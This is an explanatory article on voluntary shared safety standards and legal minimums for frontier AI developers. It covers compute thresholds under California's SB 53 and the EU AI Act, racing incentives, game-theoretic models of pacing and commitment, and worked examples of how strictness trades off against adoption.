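# Voluntary Shared Safety Standards and Legal Minimums for Frontier AI Developers

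## What shared standards and legal minimums are

A safety standard is a published description of the precautions a firm should take or the level of safety its products should reach. Many standards are voluntary. An industry body, a government or a group of researchers writes one, and firms adopt it if they see a reason to. Others are legally binding, and a firm that ignores them faces a penalty.

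Artificial intelligence now has both shared standards and legal minimums. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most such efforts remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have begun to make parts of them legally required.

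### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear cases. The category's boundary is harder to define, and it determines which firms a rule covers.

One way to define a frontier model is to compare it with other models. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum deliberately made this broader than "the best model today" so that more firms could take part. The threshold rises as models improve, without anyone having to revise the definition.

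Legislators have preferred a fixed computing threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act starts from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, so a model can fall under the EU law but not the Californian one.

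A computing threshold is practical because a firm can work out before training whether the rule will apply, whereas it often cannot predict what the finished model will be able to do. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The paper treats the threshold as a first filter, to be followed by a proper risk assessment. Newer models also gain ability by using more computing power when they answer, which a count of training operations does not include. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues for a trigger based on features of the company instead of any single model. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test.

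### Why firms undersupply safety

A developer that delays a release for another month of testing bears the full cost in staff time, computing power and customers lost to competitors, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders who are spared harm. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and a firm that does not bear that cost has too little reason to prevent it.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of others without consent, where the victims bear the harm and the product's price does not include it. They add that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harms are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

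Liability law could in principle make developers pay for the harm their models cause, but courts may struggle to connect a harm with a particular design choice. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. Schuett and colleagues note that the worst accidents could cost more than a developer is able to pay, in which case even a flawless liability system would leave victims with part of the loss.

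Some of the harm from an AI developer's carelessness falls on its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares AI to nuclear power, where an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. If one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry in the same way, each firm has a strong incentive to cut corners, because its rivals would bear most of the harm.

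Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this in a model where the precaution is to go slower. Three labs race towards far more capable AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. If the labs decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25%, which is what they lose by earning a month later.

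A lab that decides alone does a different sum. It loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% through worse odds of the prize. Against that, its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because the other two carry on. So it slows down only when a month of delay is worth three times its private loss, about 8.3%. In general the lone lab's hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

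where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's head start counts in the contest, and π the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The joint hurdle is just *r*.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the inputs, which describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and sets the model's parameters so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for a lab acting alone drops to 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle for labs acting together. The joint hurdle is not the right one for society either, because the model leaves out losses to everyone outside the labs and gains to the labs' customers.

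Limited behavioural evidence points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Company boards may behave differently from people in a game, but the result suggests that falling behind, and not only a taste for risk, can lead competitors to drop precautions.

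All this puts the first firm to adopt a standard at a disadvantage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules for how labs should support their safety claims, acknowledges that this applies to its own proposal. A lab that adopts the rules alone pays for the documentation, adversarial checking and review time, but gets no matching benefit while its competitors stay out. Those competitors may even gain from the public trust that the lab's care earns. Economists call this free riding, because the competitors benefit from safety that others pay for without contributing to it.

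### Who may join, how much a standard demands, and what happens to a firm that fails

The main arrangements that could correct this differ in who may join, how much the standard requires, and what happens to a firm that does not comply.

An *open-access standard* is a published standard that any firm may adopt voluntarily. It can be as strict as its writers choose, but a firm that finds it too demanding can reject it and risk only its reputation. One example is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of non-binding guidance on classifying and countering AI risks. Safety frameworks are a looser example. The evaluation group METR introduced the concept in 2023, and a first company tried it out that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including that one, that have published such a policy. Each company wrote its own policy without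 needing permission, so the policies share an outline but differ in what they require.

A *members-only standard* belongs to a body that can refuse or expel firms. Such a body can require more of firms than an open standard can, if membership is worth having. The closest example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. According to *Membership*, a firm must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, and publish guidelines for managing them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. In return, it joins a group of its peers and, under a March 2025 agreement described in *FMF Information Sharing*, gets access to other members' information about vulnerabilities and threats.

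The criteria cover admission but not the expulsion of members that later fall short. Members fund the Forum, and their representatives oversee it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, the body through which American nuclear operators police one another.

A *legal minimum* is a level of safety, or a set of safety duties, that the law requires of every firm it covers. The statute defines which firms are covered, whether or not they agree, and a firm can avoid coverage only by giving up the activity or moving it somewhere the law does not apply. Legislators set the level, and firms may exceed it. A firm that falls short faces fines or harsher penalties if the authorities find out.

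Some arrangements fit more than one of these categories. Firms choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but its purpose is to help them comply with mandatory duties in the AI Act.

### Results, processes and disclosure

A standard of any of these kinds must also specify what it requires. A *result standard* sets an outcome and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The EU Code comes close to this, as its signatories promise safeguards that keep systemic risks "acceptable" (wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). How demanding that promise is depends on what counts as acceptable.

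Aviation and nuclear regulators can often put a number on acceptable risk, but Bengio and colleagues observe that AI safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse based on expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). They acknowledge gaps in the evidence, and for AI that automates AI research they use the observed speed of progress instead.

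A *process standard* prescribes steps. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge without penalties that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, and sets no limit on risk or speed. An inspector can verify such steps fairly easily, but a firm can complete all of them and still release a dangerous model.

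Schuett and colleagues consider a closely related choice between specific rules and broad principles. Rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are more open to dispute. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge grows. This recommendation depends on the assumption that developers currently understand safety practice better than regulators do, and they accept that anyone who doubts this should want more rules from the start.

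A *disclosure standard* requires a firm to tell others what it does. In AI, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set their danger thresholds and use outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds itself, so disclosure works indirectly, through customers, investors, journalists and officials who read the documents and react. SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Because developers choose how much to promise and the state can hold them to it, some may be tempted to promise less.

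### Strictness, adoption and aggregate risk

Debates about standards often run together three quantities that can move in different directions.

*Strictness* is how much safety effort a standard requires of a firm that follows it. A standard's risk labels are a poor guide to its strictness. Among the frameworks Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's bars the release of a model that reaches "High" risk, while Microsoft's calls for further review and mitigation at its "High" level.

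*Adoption* is the number or share of firms that take up a standard and keep to it. Whether firms keep to a standard is harder to observe than whether they sign it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven fulfilment, and report few external checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks. Part of the difficulty, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that under the voluntary commitments the labs define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results.

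*Aggregate risk* is the chance of serious harm from the whole industry, adopters and non-adopters together. This is the risk the public has an interest in, and neither of the others determines it alone. As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 4% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of one another, and a standard lowers that chance for firms that follow it. Aggregate risk is then one minus the product of each firm's chance of not causing a disaster that year.

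| Standard | Firms that keep to it | Yearly risk of each adopter | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | – | 18.5% |
| Moderate, voluntary | 4 of 5 | 1% | 7.8% |
| Strict, voluntary | 3 of 5 | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| Perfect, voluntary | 3 of 5 | 0% | 7.8% |
| Moderate, compulsory | 5 of 5 | 1% | 4.9% |

In this example, the strict standard halves each adopter's risk, but one fewer firm adopts it, and the industry's total risk rises. Even if the strict standard made its adopters perfectly safe, total risk would only fall back to its level under the moderate standard. In the table, total risk is lowest when every firm follows a moderate standard.

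Developers distinguish in their policies between one firm's safety efforts and the overall risk. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models. A firm might therefore relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI defend this by arguing that strict measures at one company sometimes do little to reduce overall risk. That may be true in a given case, but one firm's weak safeguards can then lead other firms to weaken theirs.

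The arithmetic ignores changes that would happen in practice. Firms that stay outside a standard may take customers from those inside it. Regulators have to find the firms that break a law, and the law's effect depends on which firms it covers. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak legal minimum can backfire if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose model for particular uses, whereas suitable minimums on both those companies and the model's creator improve safety and performance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which directly models competition between the companies that adapt the model, finds no such backfiring, so even the direction of the effect can depend on how the market works. The question is therefore when making a standard stricter or compulsory lowers aggregate risk.

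## Why a firm adopts a standard it could ignore

A frontier developer is free to ignore an open-access standard, and may lose ground to its rivals if it is the only one to follow it. Firms still adopt such standards, and may do so because the standards cost them little, because somebody rewards them for it, because they expect their rivals to do the same, or because they hope to avoid a law. Each of these motives applies only under certain conditions.

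### When following the standard is cheap

The body that writes a standard can give away much of what a firm needs to follow it, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, software that blocks harmful requests and templates for safety documents. Otherwise each developer would have to build its own. A firm that already wanted to do some safety work may adopt the standard for this help alone.

Free tools remove only part of the burden of adopting a standard, though. A free test suite does not shorten the reviews that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists among the burdens of adoption, or the weeks-long wait for results before a release. It also does not restore the lead that a lab loses by waiting, which is the main drawback of delay in Gan's model.

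*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy too early when the first to market gains an advantage, and that this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. Such a firm gives up little by adopting a standard that requires it to wait, so its adoption is weak evidence that the standard changed anything.

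Free safety tools also free up staff and computing power, which a firm may use to move faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on how many firms are racing. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to spend on both. When many firms are racing, the effect reverses. Safety tools are more limited in use than the general resources in the model, but the same caution seems to apply.

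### When somebody pays for safety

Customers who care about the harm can reward adopters if they can tell which suppliers follow the standard. For example, a government department that buys only from adopters gives them a competitive advantage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes this approach, but concedes that it does not remove the disadvantage for a lab that competes purely on capability.

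*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out how far customer demand can go. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers the lost reputation or the fine, and the provider loses nothing directly. Both can make the chatbot safer by paying for more training data. Each agency adds to the provider's safety work until the total reaches

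*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where *b* is the size of the accident costs that more data could reduce, *A* how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, λ the price of data, and β how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. If β is 1, the formula is a square root, so accidents that cost four times as much lead an agency to aim for twice as much safety. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

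The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only the part of that benefit it can win in fee negotiations. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain with it one at a time. Competition among the agencies, however, generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise joint profit, because a safer product takes customers from rivals.

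Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so only part of their customers' demand for safety reaches them. In the model, fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work both raise investment in safety, but fines reduce profits and may slow the uptake of AI, while subsidies cost public money. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, an important omission here because a travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that does not mislead its customers, but little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

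Insurers could charge adopters lower premiums if adoption reduces claims and insurers can verify that a firm has adopted the standard. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may look at what a published standard recommends, so following the standard could help the developer's defense. Both benefits depend on someone tracing a harm to a firm that can afford to pay for it. Adoption can also add legal risk, because failing to meet a standard the firm signed gives plaintiffs evidence against it.

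It matters that these penalties fall on the firm responsible. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe ruins everyone, whichever firm deploys first. Each firm faces the same loss whether it deploys or waits, so even a much larger catastrophe would not deter it. Private liability does raise the cost of unsafe deployment, because only the firm that deployed the system has to pay.

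### When rivals will do the same

A firm that would lose by adopting alone may still adopt if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt a standard without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and represent one firm's profit.

| | Rival adopts | Rival ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 6 | 1 |
| Firm ignores, with a small advantage over an adopter | 4 | 3 |
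| Firm ignores, with a large advantage over an adopter | 8 | 3 |

Let *p* be the firm's estimate of the probability that its rival will adopt the standard. The firm's expected payoff from adopting is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. If the payoff from ignoring the standard while the rival follows it is 4, the expected payoff from ignoring it is 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*. Adopting is at least as good when 1 + 5*p* ≥ 3 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 1/2.

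In this case expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each firm expects the other to adopt the standard, both adopt it and earn 6. If each expects the other to ignore it, both ignore it and earn 3, though each would prefer that both adopt. Publishing a standard can help even without a penalty, because it gives each firm the same description of what they are supposed to do and a reason to think the other will do it.

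If ignoring the standard while the rival follows it pays 8, ignoring pays 3 + 5*p* on average, which is 2 more than adopting for every value of *p*, so publishing a standard changes nothing. Between these cases, if the payoff from ignoring while the rival adopts is *t*, adopting is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 2/(8 − *t*) confident that its rival will adopt. That threshold is two-thirds when *t* is 5 and complete certainty when *t* is 6, and above 6 adopting is never worthwhile.

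Free tools and rewards change these numbers. If they are worth 1 to an adopter, the confidence the firm needs in the small-advantage case falls from one half to one quarter. In the large-advantage case, ignoring the standard is still worth 1 more than adopting it. The firm would change its choice there only if a reward for adopting, or a penalty for ignoring, were worth more than 2. It would then adopt the standard regardless of what its rival did.

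A firm that adopts a standard because its rivals have may drop it if they do, and several developers' frameworks allow for this. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's provision on competitive dynamics can make the company more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities, but not less. Such a provision makes a framework easier to adopt because the firm doesn't risk being the only careful one.

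Some experimental evidence suggests that people become less careful when their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, paired participants recruited online as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step forward, or Unsafe and moved one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

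A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices was 64.0% when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured by a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

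That finding came from exploratory analysis after the predictions had failed, and it is less certain than it looks. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the matching exploratory regression and falls just short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

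The game also differs from a developer's choice about a standard. In any single round, Unsafe had the higher payoff whatever the rival did, a setback hurt only the winner, and the players had no pledge to sign. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's carelessness, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would match a rival's adoption of a standard.

### When rivals can see a firm slow down

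Firms can choose at different times and revise their choices. A developer that visibly slows down may lead its rivals to do the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

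In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Both firms then face a risk that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends the profits of both. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

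Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing* with *pacing*. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of the threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the rate safety progresses. Pacing resembles both firms adopting a strict standard that nobody enforces.

Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the danger from racing is smaller than this, both firms are better off racing. A leader whose rival will race anyway loses more by slowing down, because it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. The danger must exceed this larger amount for slowing down to be the better choice regardless of what the rival does. These two amounts divide the possible levels of danger into three regions. In the table, "effective hazard" is the constant rate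 of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and uses an effective hazard of 0.9. With the paper's discount rate of 3, two equal firms at the threshold would each get 0.40 times their current profit if both paced and 0.345 times if both raced, so both prefer pacing together. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. The leader will therefore slow down only if it expects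 the rival to stop racing once they are level. As in the small-advantage case of the two-firm game, a shared standard could lead the firms to pace by changing what they expect of each other.

In the low-hazard region a standard has nothing to coordinate, because both firms do better by racing. Racing may not be better for the public, since the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of society's losses into account. Pacing can also fail in the middle region if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

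Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because it reduces the extra growth that firms can gain by racing. Greater danger and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain. But firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities, at least when risk rises in proportion to the gap between the two.

This assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. In practice, developers have internal models they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

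In the middle region, if the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers but a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of the model's time. With a lag of that length, by the time the rival's response reached the market, a firm that raced in secret would be earning about 84% more than if it had paced. With any longer lag, secrecy moves the firms from the small-advantage case of the two-firm game to the large-advantage case, where each would rather race while the other paces, although both would be better off pacing.

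Firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Even a purely self-interested developer therefore has a reason to adopt a disclosure standard, as long as its rival does too. If the danger is high enough, pacing holds however long the lag is.

These results seem to conflict with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone. The difference seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the leading firm's capability determines the danger and its rival can respond. If a rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system, restraint reduces the risk much less, and a shared interest in survival is a poor reason to expect restraint.

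Restraint becomes harder with more than two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the industry's resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and that firms above that level race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

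According to the same account, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way. The effect also depends largely on rivals believing the commitment. A firm can abandon an open-access standard as freely as it adopted it, so its signature alone gives rivals little evidence of what it will do once it falls behind.

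### When breaking a promise has a cost

A penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise easier to believe. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an earlier version of the race used in the experiment. Two teams compete for a prize much larger than what they earn along the way. Skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast but gives it some chance of losing everything.

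In a model of teams racing for a prize, two careless teams reach it 1.5 times as quickly as two careful ones, so the pair does better by being careless as long as the chance of losing everything is below one-third. But a careless team that faces a careful one takes the whole prize. Teams in the model copy whichever behaviour is more successful, and carelessness spreads as long as that chance is below about 78%. Between one-third and 78%, teams end up careless although they would do better if both were careful.

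Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to be careful. The promise counts only if both make it. If a team breaks it, the other team or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down, but a team that declines to promise goes unpunished. In the lower part of the problem range, the most successful teams keep the promise when their partner also makes it, punish a partner that cheats, and skip precautions against a team that refuses. A team therefore cannot exploit careful rivals by staying out of the agreement. Where the danger is below one-third, teams mostly decline to promise and take their risks openly. This risk-taking benefits both teams, but punishing all careless teams, whether or not they had promised, could suppress it.

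Promises work less well when punishing a cheater also slows the punisher. If it slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some teams make the promise and break it. A weaker penalty from an outside institution also produces less safety in the range where it is needed.

In the model, only the two teams' welfare counts, and a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If a disaster can also hurt other people, risks that suit both teams may be bad for everyone else, and letting teams refuse the promise looks much less attractive. The mechanism also depends on careful teams treating those that make the promise differently from those that refuse it. An open-access standard gives its adopters no way to do this, but a members-only body can at least withhold its benefits from non-members.

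### When adoption may keep a law away

A firm may also adopt a voluntary standard in the hope that legislators will then see less need for a binding one. But every firm benefits if no law passes, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost each of five developers 10, that adopting a standard costs a developer 2, and that each adoption lowers the chance of the law by eight percentage points. One firm's adoption then saves the five firms 4 in total on average, but it saves the adopter only 0.8, which is less than the 2 it spent, so each firm would rather leave adoption to the others. The motive is stronger for a dominant firm whose decision could determine whether the law passes, and weaker for all firms if a law seems very unlikely or certain.

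A firm that adopts a standard mainly to prevent legislation has a reason to sign it, but much less reason to spend money on following it. This is because legislators can easily count signatures, but usually cannot tell whether a company followed its testing procedure before a release.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago Harris's account that companies may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the large-advantage case of the two-firm game, for example, neither firm would adopt the standard voluntarily, but a law that made both comply would raise each firm's payoff from 3 to 6. A developer in that position can sincerely campaign for a law requiring what it would not do voluntarily. It may also have less admirable reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of intervention warn that such rules could mainly protect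 the profits of established firms.

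## What happens when a standard gets stricter

The costs and rewards that lead firms to adopt a standard also determine how many drop it when it becomes stricter, and therefore whether total safety rises or falls.

### Strictness times adoption

Let *s* be the strictness of a standard, measured in units of safety per adopter, and *q*(*s*) the number of firms that keep to it at that strictness. If firms outside the standard supply nothing, total safety is

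*A*(*s*) = *s* · *q*(*s*)

A treaty that almost every country has joined can still achieve nothing if it is not strict. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that all but four countries had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and that compliance was perfect. But the convention did not require its parties to reduce their emissions.

The *adoption elasticity*, ε, is the percentage fall in adoption when strictness rises by one percent. Differentiating *A* gives

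*A*′(*s*) = *q*(*s*) · (1 − ε)

Total safety therefore rises with strictness when ε is below 1, stays the same when ε equals 1, and falls when ε is above 1. For example, if strictness rises by 10% and adoption falls by 5%, total safety rises by about 4.5%. If adoption falls by 20% instead, total safety falls by 12%.

Total safety is a reasonable guide to aggregate risk if a unit of safety does roughly the same good at every firm, but a poor guide to weakest-link risk, which depends on the least careful firm.

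### Ten developers and a fixed reward

Suppose each unit of safety costs the first of ten developers 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Each receives a reward worth 60 for meeting the standard, such as a contract with a customer that buys only from adopters, and nothing for falling short. A developer adopts the standard if its cost per unit multiplied by the standard's strictness, meaning the number of units required, is at most 60. The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.

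| Strictness | Adopters | Total safety | Adopters' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 165 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 330 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 210 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 180 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 120 |

Up to a strictness of 6, the reward covers every developer's costs, so all ten adopt and a stricter standard produces more safety. Beyond 6, a developer adopts only if its cost per unit is at most 60/*s*. Because costs rise in even steps, about 60/*s* developers meet that condition. Multiplying by *s* gives total safety of about 60 at any strictness above 6, so the adoption elasticity is 1. The number of adopters must be a whole number, so the total dips slightly between the levels in the table, for instance to 56 at a strictness of 8.

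Raising the standard above 6 changes which developers supply safety, but not the total amount. At 12, the five developers with the lowest costs supply as much safety as all ten did at 6, and the adopters' total cost falls from 330 to 180. Whoever pays the reward also saves money, because only five firms collect it. These savings are an advantage of the stricter standard, but the other five developers now do nothing, whereas a legal minimum of 12 would require all ten to comply.

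### When costs or rewards change with strictness

The flat total depends on the assumptions that each extra unit of safety costs a firm the same amount and that the reward does not vary with strictness. In the second column below, a developer's cost rises with the square of strictness, scaled to match the original example at a strictness of 6. In the third, costs are as in the original example, but the reward grows with the square root of strictness, so it doubles when strictness quadruples.

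| Strictness | Total safety, original example | Total safety, costs rise with the square | Total safety, reward grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 12 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

When costs rise with the square of strictness, doubling strictness from 6 to 12 leaves only two adopters, and at 20 even the lowest-cost developer drops out. The adoption elasticity is about 2, meaning that a 1% increase in strictness reduces adoption by about 2%. When the reward grows with strictness, the elasticity is about one half, and stricter standards are better throughout the table. With costs spread this evenly across developers, the elasticity equals the power at which costs rise with strictness minus the power at which the reward does.

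Rising costs seem more likely for frontier AI. The first precautions a developer takes, such as running tests written by others, are fairly cheap, while later ones may mean delaying a release. Rewards are likely to stay fixed when customers know only whether a supplier meets the standard. A published score would let customers pay more for a higher level, but they would have to understand the score and care about it.

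Developers will also accept a stricter standard if their costs are lower. If free tools halved every developer's cost in the original example, all ten would adopt the standard at a strictness of 12, and total safety would reach 120.

The effect of a stricter standard also depends on how much costs vary among developers. If all ten developers paid 5 per unit, all would adopt a standard of strictness up to 12 and none would adopt a stricter one, so total safety would fall from 120 to zero once strictness passed 12. With only a handful of frontier developers, adoption is likely to change in jumps like this, and the writers of a standard may not know at what strictness a jump will occur.

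### Agreements that hold without an outside reward

In the examples so far, somebody outside the industry pays for safety. Developers may also benefit from one another's safety, in which case they could agree to do more than each would alone. Economists have studied such voluntary agreements mostly through environmental treaties, since there is no world government to force a country to sign a treaty or keep to it.

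Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest. The same reasoning applies to firms that cannot bind one another. Unlike countries, firms can sign contracts that a court will enforce, but competition law in many countries prohibits agreements that amount to a cartel.

Suppose ten identical firms each gain 1 from every unit of total safety, whoever supplies it, and supplying *s* units costs a firm *s*²/2. Safety then costs a firm *s* per unit at the margin, so a firm acting alone supplies 1 unit. If *k* firms agree to maximize their combined gain net of costs, each supplies *k* units, because each unit benefits all *k* members. Firms outside the agreement still supply 1 unit each.

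| Members | Each member supplies | Total safety | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

An agreement lasts if no member would do better by leaving. In a group of four, a firm can raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving, so the group does not last. In a group of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. If firms stay when they are indifferent, three is the largest group that lasts.

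When one of *k* members leaves, total safety falls by 2(*k* − 1) and that firm saves (*k*² − 1)/2. A firm stays only if the fall in safety is at least as large as its saving, which requires *k* to be 3 or less. This condition does not depend on the number of firms in the industry, so the limit is three members whether there are ten firms or a hundred.

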